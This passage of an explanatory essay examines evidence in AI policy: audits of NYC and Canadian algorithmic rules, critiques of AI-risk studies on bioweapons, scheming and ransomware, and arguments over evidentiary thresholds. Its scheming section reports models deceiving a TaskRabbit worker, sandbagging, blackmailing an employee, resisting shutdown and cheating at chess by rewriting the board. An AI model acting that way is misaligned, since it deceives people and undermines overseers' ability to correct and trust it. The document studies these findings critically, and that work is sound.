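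An audit by the New York State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency also struggled to identify violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the state auditors found 17 among the same companies. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

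The law may still have changed behaviour. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, September 2024) reported such an effect in its headline, when a public tracker listed 25 companies with published audits. If some employers gave up their tools rather than pay for an audit and publish it, the audit requirement changed what they did even though no audit result had gone against them. A headline is weak evidence of this, and it doesn't show that these employers had the most biased tools.

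### Why stopped systems are hard to find

The strongest evidence against the charge would be a list of systems that departments dropped or redesigned because of a bad assessment. Canada's publication rules would hide most such cases. A department has to publish an assessment only before it puts a system into use, so it need not publish one for a project it abandoned at the design stage. Since the published assessment is the final one, readers can't see whether a system moved from Level III to Level II because engineers changed the system or because officials changed their answers.

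The public record could contain only systems that went ahead even if assessments had stopped half of all proposed systems. The lack of refusals in that record is therefore almost no evidence that assessments are a formality. The government can't use the record to show that assessments work, either.

### Rules that would make refusal possible

Canada could remedy much of this cheaply. If departments had to publish the design-stage assessment as well as the final one, even for abandoned projects, readers could see what had changed. The Treasury Board Secretariat could count an unknown answer to a risk question as high risk, which would give departments a reason to find out. It could also send a random sample of Level I assessments to outside reviewers. A full review takes perhaps one to three months, which is too long to do for every minor system, but any department that might be picked would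 need to be ready to defend its score.

Giving an outside body the power to refuse Level III systems would answer the charge more directly. But it would give departments a stronger motive to score their systems at Level II, so it would work only if someone independent checked the scores first. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed milder changes. A senior official in the department would approve systems at the two lower levels. Departments would send the Secretariat a summary of how each system complied before launching it, and would record complaints and use them to correct problems. The Secretariat could recommend actions, but the draft didn't give it a veto.

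Publication helps only if it gives outsiders something to dispute. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries in the register of AI systems that Canada's government released in November 2025. Nearly a quarter did not specify their data, and few explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The paper calls the result "visibility without contestability". A department could fill in an impact assessment with as little detail as these register entries. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that Britain's data protection regulator found many legally required privacy assessments lacked the necessary detail.

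All of these rules also depend on the government knowing which systems exist. State auditors criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. That is progress in disclosure, but an agency can still avoid an assessment by leaving its system off the list.

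## Claims about AI risk and demands for more evidence

A department that assesses its own software has a reason to find small effects, whereas some people who study AI risk have a reason to find large ones, because an alarming result can help them win regulation, funding or attention. Critics accuse them of producing evidence to fit the conclusion they want. Other critics accuse companies and their allies of calling for "evidence-based" policy because waiting for evidence delays regulation. The critics use terms such as "propaganda" and "deny and delay", but much of what they describe would fit the 2006 parliamentary committee's definition of policy-based evidence making.

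### The charge against risk research

The argument is that researchers, or the people who fund them, already want a particular policy and so design studies that would give an alarming result whether or not the danger is real. On this account, policy papers and news stories then cite the results without their caveats, and a government that acts on them mistakes somebody's policy preference for a finding.

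Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes two critics who hold versions of this view. David Sacks, Donald Trump's "AI czar", said the tests were "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most papers on AI scheming "skip basic scientific rigor" and rely on cherry-picked results. Krier's allegation about method is easier to check than Sacks's about motive.

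### Chatbots and biological weapons

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, makes the most detailed case for the charge of policy-based evidence making. It examines a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify. 1a3orn followed up the paper's citations on biological weapons to find out whether a chatbot told people anything they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and whether the main obstacle to making such weapons was a lack of information rather than a lack of equipment or laboratory skill.

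In the experiment that policy papers cited most, students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and described ways to obtain them. No group attempted the task with only a search engine, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. In a second experiment, people with some training in biology questioned two versions of the Llama 2 model, one with its safeguards removed. They found several, but not all, of the steps needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers had already compiled all the steps from websites and scientific papers. This experiment also had no search-only group.

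1a3orn concluded that, apart from Anthropic's unpublished tests, nothing in the chain of citations could have shown open models to be safe. That is slightly too strong, because useless answers from the chatbots would have been reassuring. But useful answers were likely whether the chatbots added to the danger or merely repeated what a search would find, so they were probably only weak evidence of added danger.

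Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had funded many of the organisations in the chain, including GovAI. 1a3orn suggested that its grantees might have left out the control groups by mistake, or that the foundation "got what they paid for", or something in between. Smith, a reader of the post, replied that the foundation had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. That funding is hard to reconcile with the foundation buying one conclusion. 1a3orn had also complained that people worried about AI were ignoring a paper with a similar message. Perhaps the bias came more from what people cited than from what the foundation funded.

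In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, a co-author of the policy paper accepted the criticism of the cited literature as valid. An author of the second experiment agreed in the same discussion that a search-engine control would have made it much more rigorous, and that the experiment did not show that current open models were a significant danger. The author still expected future models to be dangerous because they would act as cheap expert tutors. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the policy paper's distinction between current and future models, but objected that the paper made factual claims about a distant future and recommendations for the present.

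An employee of SecureBio, the organisation behind the experiments, said that biosecurity researchers may hold evidence that would be dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who seeks laws based on secret evidence must be "absolutely above reproach" in the reasoning they do show. Governments could help by letting vetted sceptics examine the evidence in confidence.

The 2023 experiments were weak evidence, but the danger could still be real. By mid-2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) could cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI's own warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. At RAND, an American research organisation, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models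 already added to the danger. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a later report from GovAI, the institute that 1a3orn had criticised, acknowledges that it is still unclear what rising test scores mean for society. The report also prints the estimates of eleven outside reviewers next to its author's own, so readers can see how far they disagree.

### Research on scheming

Researchers who study AI risk at the UK government's AI Security Institute made a more academic version of the charge. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews research on "scheming", or pursuing unintended goals covertly and strategically, and compares it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace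 recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in work on AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind to persuade the worker to help. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had instructed or trained the models to underperform, so the result could simply show that models do what they are told. In an experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario ruled out other ways to reach its goal.

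They also suggested a control for experiments in which a model resists being shut down. In these experiments, researchers often tell the model to finish its task at all costs and then tell it to stop. The control would create a similar conflict by telling the model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If models waver just as often over desserts, their wavering over shutdown is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

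Summerfield and colleagues accepted some of the findings they reviewed. Researchers had reported that models cheated at chess against a strong program, and Summerfield's team agreed that o3 had, as it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. The team also thought that concern about AI in a "tight-knit community" of researchers could lead to motivated reasoning, which the 2006 committee's definition doesn't cover. They wanted better experiments because they took the risk seriously.

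One researcher who had worked on some of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and agreed that future work should be more rigorous. More recent work suggests the field can produce unexciting results. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a blog post, reports that models behaved about the same whether they believed they were being tested or in real use, which a separate study had also found. The post warns that cheap automated measures make errors that people notice only when they read the transcripts. Such errors could hide scheming as well as produce false signs of it, so Krier's complaint about rigour is not in itself a reason to think the danger is smaller.

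### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The clearest failure concerned ransomware, an everyday crime in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, attributed 80.83% of the ransomware attacks recorded in 2024 to attackers who used AI. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) described the figure as "comprehensive, real-world data" and the attacks as powered by AI. This went further than the working paper's claim, since a gang that used AI might have used it only to polish its emails.

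*MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* reports objections from Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who investigates such attacks. He said the paper listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, and described Emotet, which had not existed for years, as AI-driven. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that incident responders usually trace break-ins to familiar causes such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that specialists could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

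Beaumont thought that the paper resembled marketing, which is plausible given Safe Security's involvement. But anyone judging the paper by its affiliations would also have to weigh MIT's reputation against the company's involvement. The main problem was that nobody could see how the researchers would have decided that an attack did not involve AI. Without knowing that, readers can learn almost nothing from the 80% figure about the true share of attacks that did.

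### A warning that also advertises the product

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Potential customers could also take the warning as a sign that Anthropic had built something unusually powerful. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not clearly establish how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

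Nobody could have worked out from Anthropic's motive which half of the claim was better supported. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with something to gain from a frightening announcement would make one 95% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. A reader who thought the danger 50% likely should raise that estimate to 61% after the announcement. If a reviewer who is right 80% of the time then confirms the claim, the estimate should rise to 86%, and if the reviewer rejects it, the estimate should fall to 28%. The review should therefore change the reader's estimate far more than the announcement does.

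This calculation assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the company's. They are only partly independent if the reviewer relies on public evidence and much of it comes from the company. Holding back a product also loses sales, which is some sign that Anthropic believed its own warning, although exclusivity can be good advertising.

### The charge against demands for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the evidence on AI is lopsided because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers also advise companies against writing dangers down, in case the documents are used in court. Some harms are hard to measure, and a new kind of disaster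 leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. They argue that if a government waits for strong evidence before it makes any rules, companies can keep the evidence weak.

Demands for more evidence of AI risk have precedents in the debates over tobacco and fossil fuels. Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subjects hidden and ask readers to guess which is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. All three argue that the evidence is too weak to justify acting.

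The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't establish bad faith, because an honest sceptic would say much the same thing as a paid one. The precedents are also all cases in which the warnings proved right, and they include none in which regulators waited and the feared harm never came. The tobacco companies were culpable because they promoted doubt in public while, as Bommasani and colleagues recount, their own research confirmed the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Casper and colleagues offer no comparable documents from AI companies, and Bommasani and colleagues say they are not attributing the same motives to those companies.

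*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues criticize the paper for not disclosing that five of the seventeen researchers who wrote it had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. The researchers later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. Many of them have since published their ties and called on governments to generate evidence through testing before release, public disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. These measures would give regulators more information, which suggests that the group is not trying to keep them uninformed.

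### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as record-keeping requirements. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone the first kind, but see it as a reason to adopt the second. Their fifteen regulatory goals include registering powerful models with the government, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine of these fully in place, while Britain, Canada and the United States each had one, a government institute for AI.

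This distinction gives a better test of sincerity than the wording of an appeal for evidence. People who want more evidence should usually support cheap ways of collecting it, though they might still object to the cost or fear that reporting rules will lead to tougher ones. Casper and colleagues reply that big developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that tougher rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But most of the fifteen goals would produce evidence of danger, so a government would need separate evidence of benefits before using the results to ban anything.

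When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued for policy based on empirical evidence and asked three academics to lead a study. The resulting report takes no position on any bill, but Bommasani and colleagues reject the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They include simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons, and point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They recommend more transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection.

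They also warn that delay can close off options. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security for years, but the network's basic design was already becoming hard to change. At the same time, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The 2023 experiments on biological weapons did not make that comparison.

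### Who brings evidence to regulators

If companies were using technical evidence to overwhelm regulators, their formal submissions might show it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected responses to 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed very short submissions, duplicates from mass campaigns and other unsuitable files, which cut 13,698 comments to 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the citations, checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter at equal comment length.

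| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited less than every other kind of organisation. They were not clearly more likely to cite their own work, and 38 commenters from several sectors accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, although companies can also lobby in private. Tran and colleagues also suggest that businesses' low use of citations conflicts with industry calls for evidence-based policy. But their business category covers firms of every kind, and they did not check whether the firms making those calls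 were the ones citing little.

Tran and colleagues interpret the results using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to narrow the choice towards a favoured policy, and honest brokers, who use it to widen the range of options. They class businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cite more of every kind of source. Citation counts can't support that conclusion, since a campaign group could cite fifty papers that all favour the same ban, and the researchers did not examine what commenters used each citation to argue.

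### Choosing how much evidence is enough

Both charges depend on the evidentiary threshold, which is how much evidence of harm or benefit a government demands before it acts. In the simplest case, a rule is worth adopting if the probability that the risk is real, multiplied by the harm the rule would then prevent, exceeds the rule's cost. The threshold probability is therefore the cost divided by the preventable harm. The table uses invented figures and assumes everyone agrees that the risk has a 10% probability of being real.

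| | Cost of rule | Harm prevented if the risk is real | Probability needed | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule, opponent's figures | £20bn | £40bn | 50% | Wait |
| Strict rule, supporter's figures | £2bn | £200bn | 1% | Act |
| Reporting rule, opponent's view of the harm | £0.1bn | £4bn | 2.5% | Act |

The opponent and the supporter reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. An opponent can raise the threshold by exaggerating the cost, or by accepting only harm that has already happened. A supporter can lower it almost to zero by describing a large enough catastrophe. The third row is for a reporting rule, assumed to prevent a tenth of the harm that the opponent expects a strict rule to prevent. The reporting rule is still worth adopting because it costs little, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for collecting evidence first.

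People can also change the threshold for evidence by changing what they compare AI with. A chatbot may look dangerous compared with a search engine but not compared with a biology tutor. Governments can demand weaker evidence of AI's benefits than of its risks. British ministers promoted AI using a £400 billion estimate that no outsider could reproduce, so it would be inconsistent for them to insist on controlled experiments before asking developers for safety reports.

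Setting a threshold in advance would make these moves easier to spot. Before any trial, a government could specify a harmless laboratory task and commit to requiring safeguards if novices with the model outperformed novices with only a search engine by a stated margin. People who disagree about the likely result could still agree on the test, and neither side could redefine success afterwards.

Some AI companies already set themselves thresholds of this kind. In February 2025, Anthropic's rules required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training build weapons of mass destruction. Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 that May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was cautious, but failing to rule out an ability is a very different standard of proof from showing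 that the model has it. A fixed threshold therefore needs a rule for unclear results, and someone other than the developer has to keep it fixed.

The commitment should work in both directions. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn doubted that supposedly temporary limits on open models would ever loosen, and said a credible promise to raise them over time would ease the worry. A government could make that promise by writing down which test results would end the restriction.
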